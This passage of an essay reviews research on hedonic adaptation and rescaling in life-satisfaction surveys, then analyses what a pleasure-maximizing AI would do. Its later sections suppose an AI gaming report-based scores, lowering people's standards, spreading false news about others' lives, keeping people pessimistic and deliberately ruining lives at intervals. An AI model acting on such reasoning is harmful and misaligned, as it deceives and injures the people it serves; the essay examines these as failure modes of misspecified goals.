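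Large household panels have made the better test possible. The German Socio-Economic Panel has asked a representative sample of people about their life satisfaction every year since 1984, so researchers can look up how satisfied someone was years before a divorce or a layoff. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined results from 188 publications, covering 65,911 people, that measured well-being before and after marriage, divorce, bereavement, childbirth, unemployment, reemployment, retirement or moving. The events had different effects, but how desirable people generally consider an event did not explain the differences.

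Luhmann and Intelisano conclude from this and other reviews that people on average adapt to marriage, childbirth and divorce within a few years and to widowhood more slowly, while changes after unemployment and disability are more lasting. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) reached similar conclusions from twenty years of the German data in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*. They could not rule out complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or a layoff, but they found little sign that men adapt to unemployment.

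Most of these studies measured only life satisfaction, but a pleasure-maximizing goal counts feelings. The most relevant panel study measured both. *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing* (Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues, 2020) used an annual survey of Australian households that began with 13,969 people. Participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They also answered nine questions about their feelings and energy, such as whether they had been happy or felt worn out, which Kettlewell and colleagues combined into a measure of affect.

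For each of 18 events, the researchers compared people's scores with the same people's scores two to three years before the event, and followed them for up to four years afterward. They also adjusted for other events, because a divorce often comes with a move and a loss of money. Their main findings were:

| Event | Life satisfaction | Felt pleasure (affect) |
|---|---|---|
| Major financial gain | Lasting gain | Little overall gain, none left by two years |
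| Retirement | Lasting gain | No overall effect |
| Marriage, birth of a child | Overall gain | No overall effect |
| Promotion | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |
| Death of a spouse or child | Large loss, shrinking by two years | Large loss, shrinking by two years |
| Separation | Lasting loss | Lasting but smaller loss |
| Serious injury or illness | Lasting loss | Lasting loss |
| Major financial loss | Lasting loss | Lasting loss |

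Within two years, people had adapted emotionally to every positive event. No event produced an overall gain in both life satisfaction and felt pleasure. Separation, injury or illness, and financial loss reduced both, and these effects did not fade.

The affect measure is imperfect. The best way to measure feelings is probably experience sampling, in which researchers prompt people at random moments to report how they feel, but that is impractical in a survey this large. When Kettlewell and colleagues limited the analysis to people with complete records, the results were similar but less precise, and some effects of positive events were no longer statistically significant.

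These findings are also averages. Mancini, Bonanno and Clark (2011) describe earlier panel research in which the people whose wellbeing rose most after marrying kept some of the gain, and those whose wellbeing fell most after a bereavement took much longer to recover. An AI that relied on the average curve would overestimate how well some people cope, and might give up on changes that would have lasting benefits for others.

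### Money won at random

People who come into money may differ from people who don't in many other ways. A lottery largely removes this problem, because chance decides who gets how much. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) used this randomness to repeat the 1978 comparison with far more people over a much longer time.

The researchers sent a questionnaire to Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw, and 3,362 responded. Some had won scratch-card prizes that took them to a daily television show, where a further draw set their winnings at between $7,000 and $700,000. The researchers compared only players who had the same chance of winning each amount. Their covering letter did not mention lotteries, so that people would not answer with their winnings in mind. They also published their analysis plan before seeing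 the answers.

Their 2018 working paper gives the effect of each $100,000 won, after tax:

| Measure | Effect, in standard deviations | Effect on the measure's own scale |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.09 on a scale from 1 to 6 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | 0.07 on a scale from 12 to 48 |

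The effects on happiness and mental health were too small to distinguish from zero. The mental health score comes closest to measuring felt pleasure, because it is based on twelve questions about how often people had various good and bad feelings in the past two weeks. The happiness question began "All things considered", so it measured partly a judgement and partly a feeling.

The winners' gain in life satisfaction did not fade. Among those who had won at least 11 years earlier, $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.058 standard deviations, more than in the whole sample. Most winners had spent the money gradually and saved much of it, so they were still wealthier when they answered the survey.

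These effects are nonetheless small. If they scaled up evenly, raising one person's life satisfaction by one point would cost about $1.4 million. The true cost would probably be higher, since each additional dollar tends to matter less to someone already rich.

Lindqvist and colleagues converted the 1978 study's result to the same units as their Swedish results and got a gain in happiness of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000, almost the same as their own 0.016. The average prize in the 1978 study was $1.18 million in 2011 prices, much larger than in most later research, although the Replication Index chapter criticizes the study for using modest winnings. The study had too few winners to measure such a small effect.

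### Feelings and judgements

Luhmann and colleagues found that most events affected life satisfaction more strongly and consistently than feelings. The Australian and Swedish studies suggest the same pattern. Money, marriage and retirement can raise people's life satisfaction for years while doing little for how they usually feel.

But a small effect on feelings doesn't show that a larger one has faded. In Australia, people did adapt emotionally to good events. In Sweden, the effect on happiness was small but showed no sign of shrinking, and it was if anything larger, at 0.038 standard deviations, among people who had won at least 11 years earlier. Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed no one in the first five years, so an early burst of pleasure may have already passed, or the money may never have made people feel much better.

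This difference would matter to a pleasure-maximizing AI because if a change never produced much pleasure, stopping people from adapting to it would add almost none. The AI would have to change something else.

Moods may also have a set point in a way that judgements of life satisfaction do not. The psychologist Robert Cummins has proposed that the body keeps mood within a narrow personal range, much as it regulates temperature, and that only strong or prolonged challenges push it out. Bruce Headey argues from decades of survey data that people can change their long-term happiness through the partners they choose and how they spend their time. Luhmann and Intelisano note that Cummins is writing about mood, whereas Headey's evidence is about life satisfaction. Both could therefore be right, in which case the more optimistic findings about lasting happiness would be less relevant to a goal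 that counts only feelings.

Life satisfaction is also subject to adaptation. In a randomized trial in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, some extremely poor families received prefabricated houses to replace shacks made of materials such as cardboard and tin. According to the Replication Index chapter, these families stayed more satisfied with their housing, but their gain in satisfaction with their quality of life had disappeared after about 28 months. German panel members who moved to homes they liked better also stayed more satisfied with their housing, but their life satisfaction hardly changed. The chapter suggests that people don't think of their housing when they judge their lives as a whole. If so, these results partly reflect a problem with the survey question.

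### Misfortunes people do not get used to

Unemployment is the best-documented exception to adaptation. According to the Replication Index chapter, life satisfaction falls when people lose their jobs and stays low until they find new ones. It then recovers but does not rise above its earlier level. If unemployment had lowered people's neutral point, a new job should have raised their satisfaction above that level. Much of the damage seems to come from lost income, but people also lose status, a daily routine and a sense of purpose.

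Luhmann and Eid (2009), in *Does it Really Feel the Same?*, found in the German data that people did not get used to repeated unemployment. Their life satisfaction was lower with each new spell. But people were more satisfied at their second divorce than at their first.

Studies that seem to show people quickly get over losing a job may have missed some of the harm. In Australia, Kettlewell and colleagues found that being fired had little effect on wellbeing after they took other events into account. But people who were fired may have found work again within months, and the researchers had also adjusted for the financial losses that often follow. *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* (Howard, Overall and Sibley, 2022) compared 1,361 New Zealanders who reported a job loss with similar people who did not, and found no difference in how their wellbeing changed over the following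 year. However, the first measurement came after the job loss, so an earlier drop that persisted would have looked like no change. The study also counted resignations and job losses by partners and other relatives.

Disability is a more complicated exception. The psychologist Richard Lucas tracked people in German and British panels and found moderate to large drops in life satisfaction after the onset of a disability, with little recovery. As the Replication Index chapter points out, many of these people were older and their health was still getting worse. They therefore had new changes to adapt to each year, rather than a single fixed one.

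Another study in the chapter found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who acquired one later. For those who acquired one later, having had the disability longer did not close the gap, although it should have if people simply adapt over time. The chapter's explanation is that people born with a disability form their ambitions around it, while others have to revise ambitions they already had. Among people with spinal cord injuries, the severity of the paralysis did not predict life satisfaction, but having enough money and feeling healthy did, so a disabled person's circumstances may matter more than the impairment itself.

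Chronic pain is perhaps the clearest case where we would expect adaptation to fail, because a person in pain doesn't need to compare today with a better past to suffer. In Frederick and Loewenstein's equation, pain would have a large negative c, the part of a feeling that doesn't depend on comparison, and this part would remain however long the pain lasted. The closest evidence in the panel studies comes from Australia, where Kettlewell and colleagues found a lasting fall in felt pleasure after a serious injury or illness. They did not separate painful conditions from others, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to pain. For a pleasure-maximizing AI, relieving chronic pain would still be one of the more promising ways to improve people's circumstances, since the benefit should last as long as the relief does.

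### A gain that seems to last

Having a partner is the strongest candidate for a lasting gain. The finding that people adapt to marriage doesn't necessarily contradict this, because most couples are together long before the wedding. If researchers use the year or two before the wedding as the baseline, that baseline already includes much of the benefit.

According to the Replication Index chapter, single people in German data became happier when they moved in with a partner, and happier still around the wedding. They then returned to their level from living together before the wedding, which was higher than when they were single. *Mapping Life Satisfaction Over the First Years of Cohabitation Among Former Singles*, a 2025 study of people in Britain and Germany, also suggests that the wedding itself has little lasting effect. One year after moving in together, couples who married were more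 satisfied than those who did not, but after two years they were no more satisfied.

The chapter also compares Germans by whether they had a partner in 2008, 2012 and 2016:

| Partner in 2008, 2012 and 2016 | Average life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 7.27 |
| No, yes, yes | 7.30 |
| No, no, yes | 7.31 |
| No, no, no | 6.70 |
| Yes, no, no | 6.71 |
| Yes, yes, no | 6.36 |

People who had been with a partner for at least eight years were about as satisfied as people who had found one more recently, so the higher satisfaction of people with partners shows no sign of fading. People who had recently lost a partner were the least satisfied. Those who had lost a partner earlier were as satisfied as people who had been single throughout, but about half a point less satisfied than people with partners.

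These comparisons cannot prove that partners make people happier, because satisfied people may find and keep partners more easily. The figures also measure life satisfaction rather than feelings. Kettlewell and colleagues found no overall effect of marriage on feelings, but their baseline was two to three years before the wedding, when many couples were probably already together. It is therefore less certain whether having a partner lastingly improves how people feel.

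The partnership data also suggest that some of what looks like adaptation is people replacing what they lost. In 2008, 49 percent of the divorced people in the German panel had a partner. If finding a new partner made them more satisfied, the average for all divorced people would have recovered even if no one had got used to being alone. The same would be true of people who lose a job and find another. An AI could speed up this kind of recovery by helping people find work or companionship, without affecting adaptation itself.

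### Why losses may outlast gains

In the Australian study, the improvement in people's feelings after good events disappeared within two years, but the decline after several kinds of bad events lasted longer. The German findings on unemployment and disability also fit this pattern, though they concern life satisfaction rather than feelings. But people largely recover from bereavement, and winners of large lottery prizes remain more satisfied with their lives.

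One possible explanation is that lasting misfortunes keep causing new unpleasant experiences. An unemployed person gets another rejection letter, and someone with a serious illness has another bad night. A promotion, by contrast, may feel wonderful for a week and then become an ordinary part of work. The Replication Index chapter similarly concludes that events affect wellbeing mainly by changing people's day-to-day lives. If so, adaptation may depend mainly on whether a change keeps producing new experiences, and the misfortunes in these studies may do so more often than the good events.

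The comparison between gains and losses may also be uneven. Kettlewell and colleagues count bankruptcies among financial losses and inheritances among financial gains, but a bankruptcy may disrupt a life far more than an inheritance improves it. The average Australian in the study rated their life satisfaction at about 8 out of 10, which leaves more room to fall than to rise. Researchers can't randomly assign bankruptcies, and Lindqvist and colleagues studied lottery prizes, so they could not test whether losing $100,000 has a larger or longer effect than winning it.

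Whatever the reason, the asymmetry would affect what a pleasure-maximizing AI did first. Suppose a financial gain lifts someone's feelings by 2 points and the lift shrinks steadily to nothing over two years, adding 2 point-years in total. If a financial loss lowers their feelings by 2 points for four years without fading, preventing it saves 8 point-years. The AI would achieve four times as much by preventing the loss as by providing the gain, even though both events would feel equally important on the day they happened.

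It would also have reason to look for people who are having several misfortunes close together. Frijters, Krekel and Ulker (2020), in *Machiavelli Versus Concave Utility Functions*, found in the same Australian survey that once people have had about two negative events in a given period, each additional one does disproportionate harm. Sparing someone a third misfortune would therefore do more good than sparing someone else their first.

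## Could the fading be in the answers and not in the feelings?

Nearly all the evidence on adaptation consists of people's numerical ratings of themselves. If someone's rating returns to 7 after a good event, the pleasure may have faded. Or the person may still feel better but rate themselves more strictly, so that a 7 now stands for a better feeling than it did before. Psychologists call this change in standards scale recalibration, and economists usually call it rescaling.

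Suppose a woman's true pleasure, which no survey can measure, is 6 on a fixed scale. She rates herself one point too high and answers 7. Then she finds a better job and a quieter home, and her true pleasure rises to 8 and stays there. But she has now seen how good life can be, so she rates herself one point too low and answers 7 again. A researcher would conclude that she had adapted completely, although she feels 2 points better.

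Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, compares this to two teachers who agree on how good an essay is but give it different grades. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, express the two readings as formulas, which in words are:

Treadmill: answer = report(feeling(circumstances, standards))

Rescaling: answer = report(feeling(circumstances), standards)

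The woman's rising standards reduce her pleasure on the treadmill reading, but change only the number she gives on the rescaling reading. Her answers can be the same either way, and Prati and Senik say that no study has definitively separated the two readings.

People can have good reasons to change what a given score means to them. Some surveys define 10 as "the best possible life for you", and the best possible life improves as a country gets richer. Fabian suggests another reason. Someone who answers 8 and expects life to keep improving may keep answering 8, because a 10 would leave no way to report anything better.

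### Patients and healthy people

Health researchers took up this problem because people with serious illnesses often rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. They call a change in what a person's answers mean a "response shift". It can come from a recalibrated scale, from new values or from a new idea of what a good life is. Recalibration changes only the person's score, but Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues point out in *Are They Really That Happy?* (2008) that new values can make someone truly happier. For example, a disabled woman may come to care less about physical activity and more about spiritual pursuits, and enjoy her life more as a result.

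Recalibration does happen in some health surveys. In a 2005 study by Peter Ubel and others, older adults rated their health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health "for someone your age" than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the top was labeled only "perfect health", they apparently had people their own age in mind.

Lacey and colleagues, including Ubel and Loewenstein, then looked for recalibration in judgements of chronic illness. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate the quality of life in 25 situations, which included both diseases and ranged from having dandruff to being paralyzed from the neck down. If patients were simply more generous with numbers, they should have rated everything higher than healthy people did and ranked the situations in the same order.

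Lung patients and diabetes patients each rated and ranked their own disease higher than healthy people did, but all three groups' average ratings across the whole list were about the same. Neither patient group rated the other's disease more positively than healthy people did.

This is good evidence against a general shift in how patients use numbers. It is weaker evidence against a shift that affects only how they rate their own illness, because the researchers derived the ranks from the ratings. A patient who judged lung disease by a lower standard than other conditions would also have raised its rank, although participants saw the final order and could correct it.

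The patients' ratings of their own lives also suggest that adaptation was incomplete. On average, healthy people rated their own lives at 82.7 out of 100 and the lung disease scenario at 54.4. Patients whose condition resembled the scenario rated their own lives at 72.3. They were worse off than healthy people, but by much less than healthy people imagined.

### Remembered and recorded happiness

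Researchers can also ask people how happy they used to be and compare the answers with what they said at the time. If someone rated their happiness 7 last year but now rates last year a 5, they may be using the scale more strictly.

Fabian illustrates this with Tongans who applied for New Zealand visas in a lottery. The winners moved and typically earned much more. Researchers asked winners and losers to place themselves on a ladder from poorest to richest, and the winners placed themselves no higher than the losers did. But the winners also put themselves 0.75 rungs above where they said they had been in Tonga. The ladder measures wealth, not happiness, but it shows how people's ratings can fail to reflect a real improvement. Fabian's own two surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, found that people can say life is getting better while giving the same life satisfaction score year after year. Fabian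 designed the surveys to make faulty memory an unconvincing explanation.

Faulty memory is the main rival explanation in this research. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), Prati and Senik examined four long-running surveys of more than 60,000 adults in the United States, France, Britain and Germany. On average, people understated their past happiness and overstated how much it had improved. Happy people remembered a more favorable trend than they had reported, while unhappy people exaggerated their decline. This pattern could arise if people's current mood distorts their memories, even if they use the scale the same way throughout.

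In their 2026 paper, Prati and Senik tried to subtract the memory error. They interviewed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, assuming that nobody's scale would change much in that time. On average, people remembered their earlier answer as 0.12 points lower than it was. Prati and Senik treated this gap as normal memory error and anything beyond it as rescaling.

They applied the method to American surveys from 1959 to 2008. In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average, but in 1964 they rated their lives five years earlier at 5.92. Memory explains 0.12 of the 0.66 gap, so the method implies that the scale became stricter in those five years. Over the whole period, if only the top of the scale had moved, average satisfaction in 2008 would have been 17.2 on the 1959 scale, about two and a half times its 1959 level. If the whole scale had moved up, satisfaction would have roughly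 doubled.

The correction can also produce a decline where reported satisfaction shows none. In 2023, during the Russian invasion, Ukrainians reported the same life satisfaction as in 2018, but they remembered being much more satisfied in 2018 than they had reported at the time. Prati and Senik's corrected series falls by about two points between those years. In France and Germany, reported satisfaction held steady or rose in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, while the corrected series fell.

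The weak point is the assumption that people remember how happy they were five years ago no less accurately than how happy they were two weeks ago. Prati and Senik tested this with income, which has an objective scale, and found the same average error after one year as after two, but this may not hold for memories of happiness. An average error of 0.66 points would explain the entire gap between 1959 and 1964, though the American series still rose when they assumed errors of up to 0.6. They also assume for the sake of the exercise that no adaptation takes place, and think the truth probably lies between their series and the flat one.

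People do notice their standards changing. In the same American sample, 42 percent said their idea of the best possible life had risen over five years, 38 percent said it had not changed and 20 percent said it had fallen.

A simpler approach is to ask people whether they feel better than before. Kaiser and Prati (*Why you should measure subjective changes*, 2025) report that 37 percent of Britons whose life satisfaction score had not changed said they felt more or less satisfied than a year earlier. Across their studies, events such as a job loss or a new baby explained 4 to 12 times as much of the variation in these direct answers as in the differences between yearly scores. This suggests yearly scores miss real changes. But people may also think of a new job and infer that they must be happier, which would strengthen the link with events whether or not their feelings had changed.

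### A ruler that may have stretched

Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, uses a method that doesn't rely on memory. If each point on the scale now stands for a larger change in feeling, the same event should move people's answers by fewer points. Harrison measured how much five events changed Germans' reported life satisfaction between 1991 and 2022: losing a partner to death, separating, becoming unemployed, starting a relationship, and moving in together. The average effect fell by about 35 percent. Unemployment, for example, lowered answers by about 0.6 points at first and by about 0.3 later. If these events matter as much to people as they used to, an average answer of 7.4 in recent years corresponds to about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s.

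But a stretched scale should shrink every effect, and the effects of separation and bereavement did not clearly change. Harrison attributes this to imprecise estimates. For bereavement, the plausible range runs from a 37 percent decrease to a 72 percent increase. Losing a job may also really hurt less than it did, though Harrison considers this less likely because there is no obvious reason for people to have become less sensitive to several different events. Still, the method cannot distinguish a stretched scale from people responding less strongly to everything.

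Other research supports taking the numbers more or less at face value. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over four decades. A single number for someone's feelings predicted what they did next better than a combined set of economic and social facts. The lower people rated their jobs, partners or neighborhoods, the more likely they were to leave, and the relationship was nearly linear. People therefore seem to use the numbers in similar ways at any one time. This doesn't rule out a shared drift in how they use them, because if everyone became stricter at the same pace, the least satisfied workers would still be the most likely to quit.

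In *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, Harrison looked for such a drift by testing whether reported happiness had become worse at predicting these exits in Germany since 1990. It had not, which Harrison considers weak evidence against a shifting scale, but not against a stretching one. Commenters objected that leaving may have become easier, or that the jobs and partners available elsewhere may have improved.

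The philosopher Michael Plant defends comparing scores over time. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* explains that scores are comparable only if each step represents an equal change in feeling and each number means the same thing to different people and at different times. Plant argues that people want their answers to be understood, so they try to interpret a vague scale as others would. In *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, he cites German panel members who chose which of nine pictures best matched how their satisfaction had changed. In Harrison's summary of this line of work, people recalled their past fairly accurately, and steady scales and good memories explain this more simply than shifting scales and bad memories that happen to cancel out. However, the same research program also found the systematic memory errors described above, so the support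 for stable scales is limited.

### Would other measures avoid the problem?

Moment-by-moment sampling removes two sources of error, because people report how they feel now instead of remembering how they felt or comparing their lives with the best possible one. In 2005, Loewenstein, Baron and colleagues used this method with kidney patients on hemodialysis, a demanding treatment in which a machine cleans the blood, and found no evidence that the patients' moods were worse than those of healthy people. Patients could still have a lower standard for what counts as a good mood, so sampling only reduces the problem.

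The economists Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger argued that rescaling would affect reports of life satisfaction but not reports of feelings. If they were right, gains hidden by rescaling should still show up in reports of feelings. But in the Australian and Swedish studies, money raised people's life satisfaction for years and did little for how they felt.

Behavior doesn't depend on how people use rating scales, but it does depend on more than their feelings. Workers may stay in jobs that make them miserable because there are no others, or leave jobs they like for a better offer.

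Brain research provides some evidence that the feelings themselves fade. Prati and Senik cite findings that the brain reduces its dopamine receptors to prevent overstimulation, and that its response to a reward depends on the context. These are changes in the nervous system rather than in how people answer surveys. But to measure pleasure with a brain scan, researchers would first have to match brain signals to what people say they feel. Any drift in those answers would carry over into the measure.

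The evidence moderately favors real adaptation as the main reason felt pleasure fades after good events. The measures closest to feelings show at least as much fading as life satisfaction does, and Lacey and colleagues found no sign of recalibration where they looked for it. People who lose their jobs also give lower scores for years, so people don't simply change how they use the scale until their scores return to normal. Rescaling probably explains part of why national life satisfaction stays flat over decades, but nobody has reliably estimated how much.

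### Scoring an AI on reports

Even partial rescaling would be a problem for an AI that learned from reports. Suppose it could give people either better housing or a minor convenience. The housing would raise their true pleasure by 2 points but also make them rate any given level of pleasure 2 points lower. The convenience would raise their pleasure by 0.5 points and not change how they rate it. The reports would show a gain of 0 from the housing and 0.5 from the convenience, so the AI would choose the convenience, even though the housing would add four times as much pleasure.

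An AI that relied on life satisfaction scores could overlook harm in the same way. If Prati and Senik are right about Ukraine, it would have concluded that the invasion had not changed how satisfied people were.

An AI with the goal of maximizing pleasure would have a reason to correct such errors, because it would treat reports only as evidence about feelings. It could run better versions of these experiments and ignore any answers it had distorted. An AI with the goal of maximizing the *reports* would not have that reason, because a higher number would count as success however it came about. Similarly, a chatbot trained on approval ratings can raise its ratings by pleasing the rater instead of helping.

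Some ways to raise average reported life satisfaction are easy. Fabian mentions a finding that people report lower life satisfaction if the survey asks about politics first, so an AI could raise the average by asking about politics afterward. Fabian also considers whether extroverts feel no better than introverts and just answer more positively. If so, an AI could raise the average by turning introverts into extroverts, without making anyone feel better.

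An AI scored on reports could also lower people's standards, for instance by keeping them from hearing about better lives. If the woman in the earlier example went back to marking herself one point up, her answer would rise from 7 to 9 while her pleasure stayed at 8. Lower standards would make her happier on the treadmill reading but would change only her answer on the rescaling reading. The AI would lower her standards in either case, and no one could tell from its score whether she had become happier.

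Asking people to compare the present with the past would not prevent this. An AI scored on how much better people say they feel than they did a year ago could improve its score by persuading them that last year was worse than it was.

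## What would a maximizer do if it could only change people's circumstances?

Suppose an AI wants as much felt pleasure as possible and knows exactly how everyone feels, so it isn't misled when people rescale their answers. It can change people's incomes, homes, work and the company they keep, but it cannot alter their brains directly. It uses the equations for the moving neutral point to look for the sequence of circumstances with the largest total pleasure. Invented numbers can show which policies produce the most pleasure under these equations, but not how large the effects would be in real people.

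### A limit on total pleasure

In Frederick and Loewenstein's equations, the neutral point AL moves each period by a fraction a of the gap between it and the person's circumstances X. In the simplest case, the person's pleasure u equals that gap and has no constant part, so c is zero. The neutral point then moves by a times the pleasure, which means that

u(t) = [AL(t+1) − AL(t)] / a.

When the AI adds up the periods, every intermediate value of AL cancels out:

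total pleasure = (final AL − starting AL) / a.

The total depends only on where the neutral point starts and ends. If a is 0.2, the neutral point starts at 50, and the best circumstances the AI can provide are 100, then the total cannot exceed (100 − 50) / 0.2 = 250, however long the person lives, because the neutral point can approach 100 but never pass it.

Moving the person straight to 100 produces pleasures of 50, 40, 32 and so on. The total is 223 after ten periods and approaches 250. If the AI instead raises circumstances by 10 at a time, with a long pause after each step, each step produces about 50, so five steps also produce about 250. Either way, the average gain is at most 2.5 per period over 100 periods and 0.25 over 1,000.

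Making things worse first doesn't help either. In *Take in Your Hen*, a philosophical paper on adaptation, Gregory (2026) retells a children's story by Julia Donaldson about a woman who thinks her house is too small. A wise old man tells her to take in her hen, goat, pig and cow, one after another, and then turn them all out. The house now seems enormous to her. Suppose the animals lower her circumstances from 50 to 30 for long enough that she gets used to it. With a = 0.2, she loses 100 units while they are there and gains 100 after they leave.

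The same limit applies to harm. Lowering someone's circumstances from 100 to 50 takes at most 250 units from them, even if the change lasts for the rest of a long life. An AI that trusted this model would accept that loss to give someone else 251 units. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, considered a similar problem for governments that judge policies by how people feel. An online outline of their argument, *loewenstein and ubel 2008 on hedonic* (2015), discusses whether adaptation could really make additional cases of paraplegia neutral for welfare.

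### Circumstances that never stop improving

If there were no cap on how good someone's circumstances could get, the limit would disappear. To keep them 5 units above their neutral point forever, the AI would have to improve their circumstances by 1 unit every period, because the neutral point would rise that fast.

In *Continuous Improvement*, a 2009 blog post, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether the universe has enough resources for people's lives to keep improving. People often notice percentage changes instead of absolute ones, so they might need life to get 2 percent better every year. If the value of a life grows with the cube of the size of the brain living it, the resources each person uses would grow tenfold about every 350 years. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so this could continue for about 28,000 years. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether pleasure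 works this way, and the estimate changes completely if people are content with a fixed annual improvement. But an AI that planned to offset adaptation by improving people's circumstances would need a growing share of all resources for each person, and would have a reason to keep the number of people small.

### Pleasures that do not fade

If some pleasures have a constant part, the AI can do better by providing more of them. A pleasure with a c of 3 adds 3 units every time the person has it. If the person has it every period, its total passes the 250-unit limit in the 84th period and keeps growing. If the person lives long enough, an AI choosing between these pleasures and ones that fade completely would put nearly all its resources into the pleasures with a constant part.

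In *Does More Money Buy You More Happiness?*, Baucells and Sarin (2007) analyze a similar choice for someone with a fixed budget. They distinguish adaptive goods, such as cars, from basic goods, such as sleep and friendship. They assume people do not adapt to basic goods, so having more of them keeps giving more pleasure. In their example, a person has 100 units to spend over ten periods. Although the adaptive good has twice the weight of the basic one, the best plan spends 68 units on the basic good. A person who underestimates adaptation spends only 47 units on the basic good and gets 8.2 units of happiness instead of 12.

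An AI could correct this mistake by steering people toward more sleep and time with friends, and fewer new cars. The benefit depends on finding goods that keep their effect, and the same good can keep its effect for one person but not for another. Baucells and Sarin note that food is basic for someone who is hungry but adaptive for rich people who buy fine wine and restaurant meals.

An AI can also make fading pleasures last by rotating them. *A Taste for Variety* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Karos and Lehrer, 2024) models choices that give less satisfaction the more often a person has made them. Suppose that one activity is worth 10 and another 1, and that each loses 90 percent of its value if the person always chooses it. Someone who always chooses the better activity ends up with 1 per period. The best long-run mix includes the worse activity about 45 percent of the time and averages about 3 per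 period.

Rotation works especially well if pleasures recover while they are not in use, as they do in the model of repeated choice in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020). Suppose ten separate pleasures are each worth 10 when fresh, and a person gets used to each one at a rate of 0.2 per period and recovers at the same rate. If the AI provides a different one each period, each is still worth about 9.7 every time it comes around again, indefinitely.

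Rotation avoids the 250-unit limit only because the person does not mind going nine periods without each pleasure. If they missed each one in proportion to how used to it they had become, the losses would cancel the gains. Rotation should therefore work for songs and desserts, which people rarely miss, but it would work badly for a home or a partner.

### Slow climbs and sudden drops

So far, we have assumed that an improvement of 20 units feels twice as good as one of 10. Baucells and Sarin instead assume that the strength of a feeling grows with the square root of the change, so an improvement has to be four times as large to feel twice as good. They also weight losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

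With this response, small gains add more pleasure per unit than large ones, so spreading improvements out increases the total. Baucells and Sarin give an example in which a person spends 100 units over ten periods, gets used to each new level by the next period, and cares a little about what others have. Rising spending gives a total of 16.1, compared with 12 for equal spending. If the person starts out used to more than the budget can support, the best plan may be to stop consumption entirely for a while, let the neutral point fall, and then start increasing consumption.

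An AI that can repeat this has no limit on its total. Take a at 0.2 again, with the square-root response and losses weighted double. The following cycle lasts 20 periods:

| Periods | Circumstances, X | Neutral point, AL | Felt effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | Rise from 81 to 99 | Rises from 76 to 94 | +2.24 each, 42.5 in total |
| 20 | 0 | 95 | −19.5 |

After the terrible period, the neutral point is back at 76, so the cycle can repeat forever, gaining 23 units each time, or 1.15 per period. If the AI instead kept someone who started with a neutral point of 50 in circumstances of 100, the total would never exceed 67 units. In this model, an AI would have a reason to ruin people's lives at regular intervals. The old man in Donaldson's story does something similar, but he adds the animals one by one and removes them together, while an AI with this model would add them all at once and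 remove them one by one.

The policy depends heavily on how people respond to large losses. If pain grows with the square root of the loss, a fall of 95 units hurts only about 4.4 times as much as a fall of 5. If pain instead grew in proportion to the loss, and losses still counted double, the drop would cause 190 units of pain. The climb would produce only 95 units of pleasure, even if pleasure also grew in proportion to the gain.

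Pricing researchers have found the same dependence. Customers compare a price with what they are used to paying, so a shop can make a discount feel like a gain by first charging more. *Asymmetric Reference Price Effects and Dynamic Pricing Policies* finds that prices should rise and fall in cycles if enough customers care more about gains than losses, but stay constant if they care more about losses.

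The evidence on misfortunes also counts against sudden drops. Frijters and colleagues found that a third misfortune does disproportionate harm, which is the opposite of what a square root implies. Very slow climbs have a problem too, because people may not notice tiny improvements.

Milder versions are more plausible. Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels (2016), in *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay*, worked out how a business should order the parts of an experience. A short experience should build steadily to its best part. A long one should start well, dip in the middle and rise steeply at the end, partly because customers remember the end best.

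However, a good experience can put people in a better mood for the next one. *The Engineering of Consumer Experiences Under Affect Assimilation and Quality Contrast* compares a model with data on films, books, tourist attractions and restaurant meals. In all four, a high-quality experience made later ones seem worse by comparison, but enjoyment also carried over and made them more enjoyable. The best activity can therefore belong at the beginning or in the middle, so an AI would not always do best by starting with lower-quality activities.

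### Resetting expectations

The AI could also try to lower the neutral point without making anyone's life worse. Suppose a person has lived at 100 for 20 periods and has collected 247 of the possible 250 units. If their neutral point returned to 50, they could collect another 247. Resetting it every 20 periods would yield about 12 units per period, and resetting it every period would yield the full 50.

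A maximizer that could only change people's circumstances could still control what information they get. Daswani and Leike point out that in a fully predictable world, an agent's happiness under their definition equals the amount by which it underestimates what is coming. An AI maximizing that quantity would have a reason to keep people pessimistic and to stop them from learning that things usually turn out well.

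The AI could also influence people's comparisons with others. In Baucells and Sarin's model, the neutral point depends partly on what others have. If this comparison has a weight of 20 percent, someone who lives at 100 among people who live at 50 feels 10 units better indefinitely. The advantage disappears if everyone lives at 100, but the AI could restore it for everyone by using false news to convince each person that the others live at 50.

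The false news would have to be believable and close to people's own lives. Baucells and Sarin observe that children don't appreciate their food more when parents remind them of starving children far away. The same children enjoy warm cider after a game in the cold. So an AI might find real hardship more effective than stories about it, in which case it would return to the drops.

Erasing memories might also lower the neutral point, but doing so directly would mean acting on the brain.

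### Slowing adaptation itself

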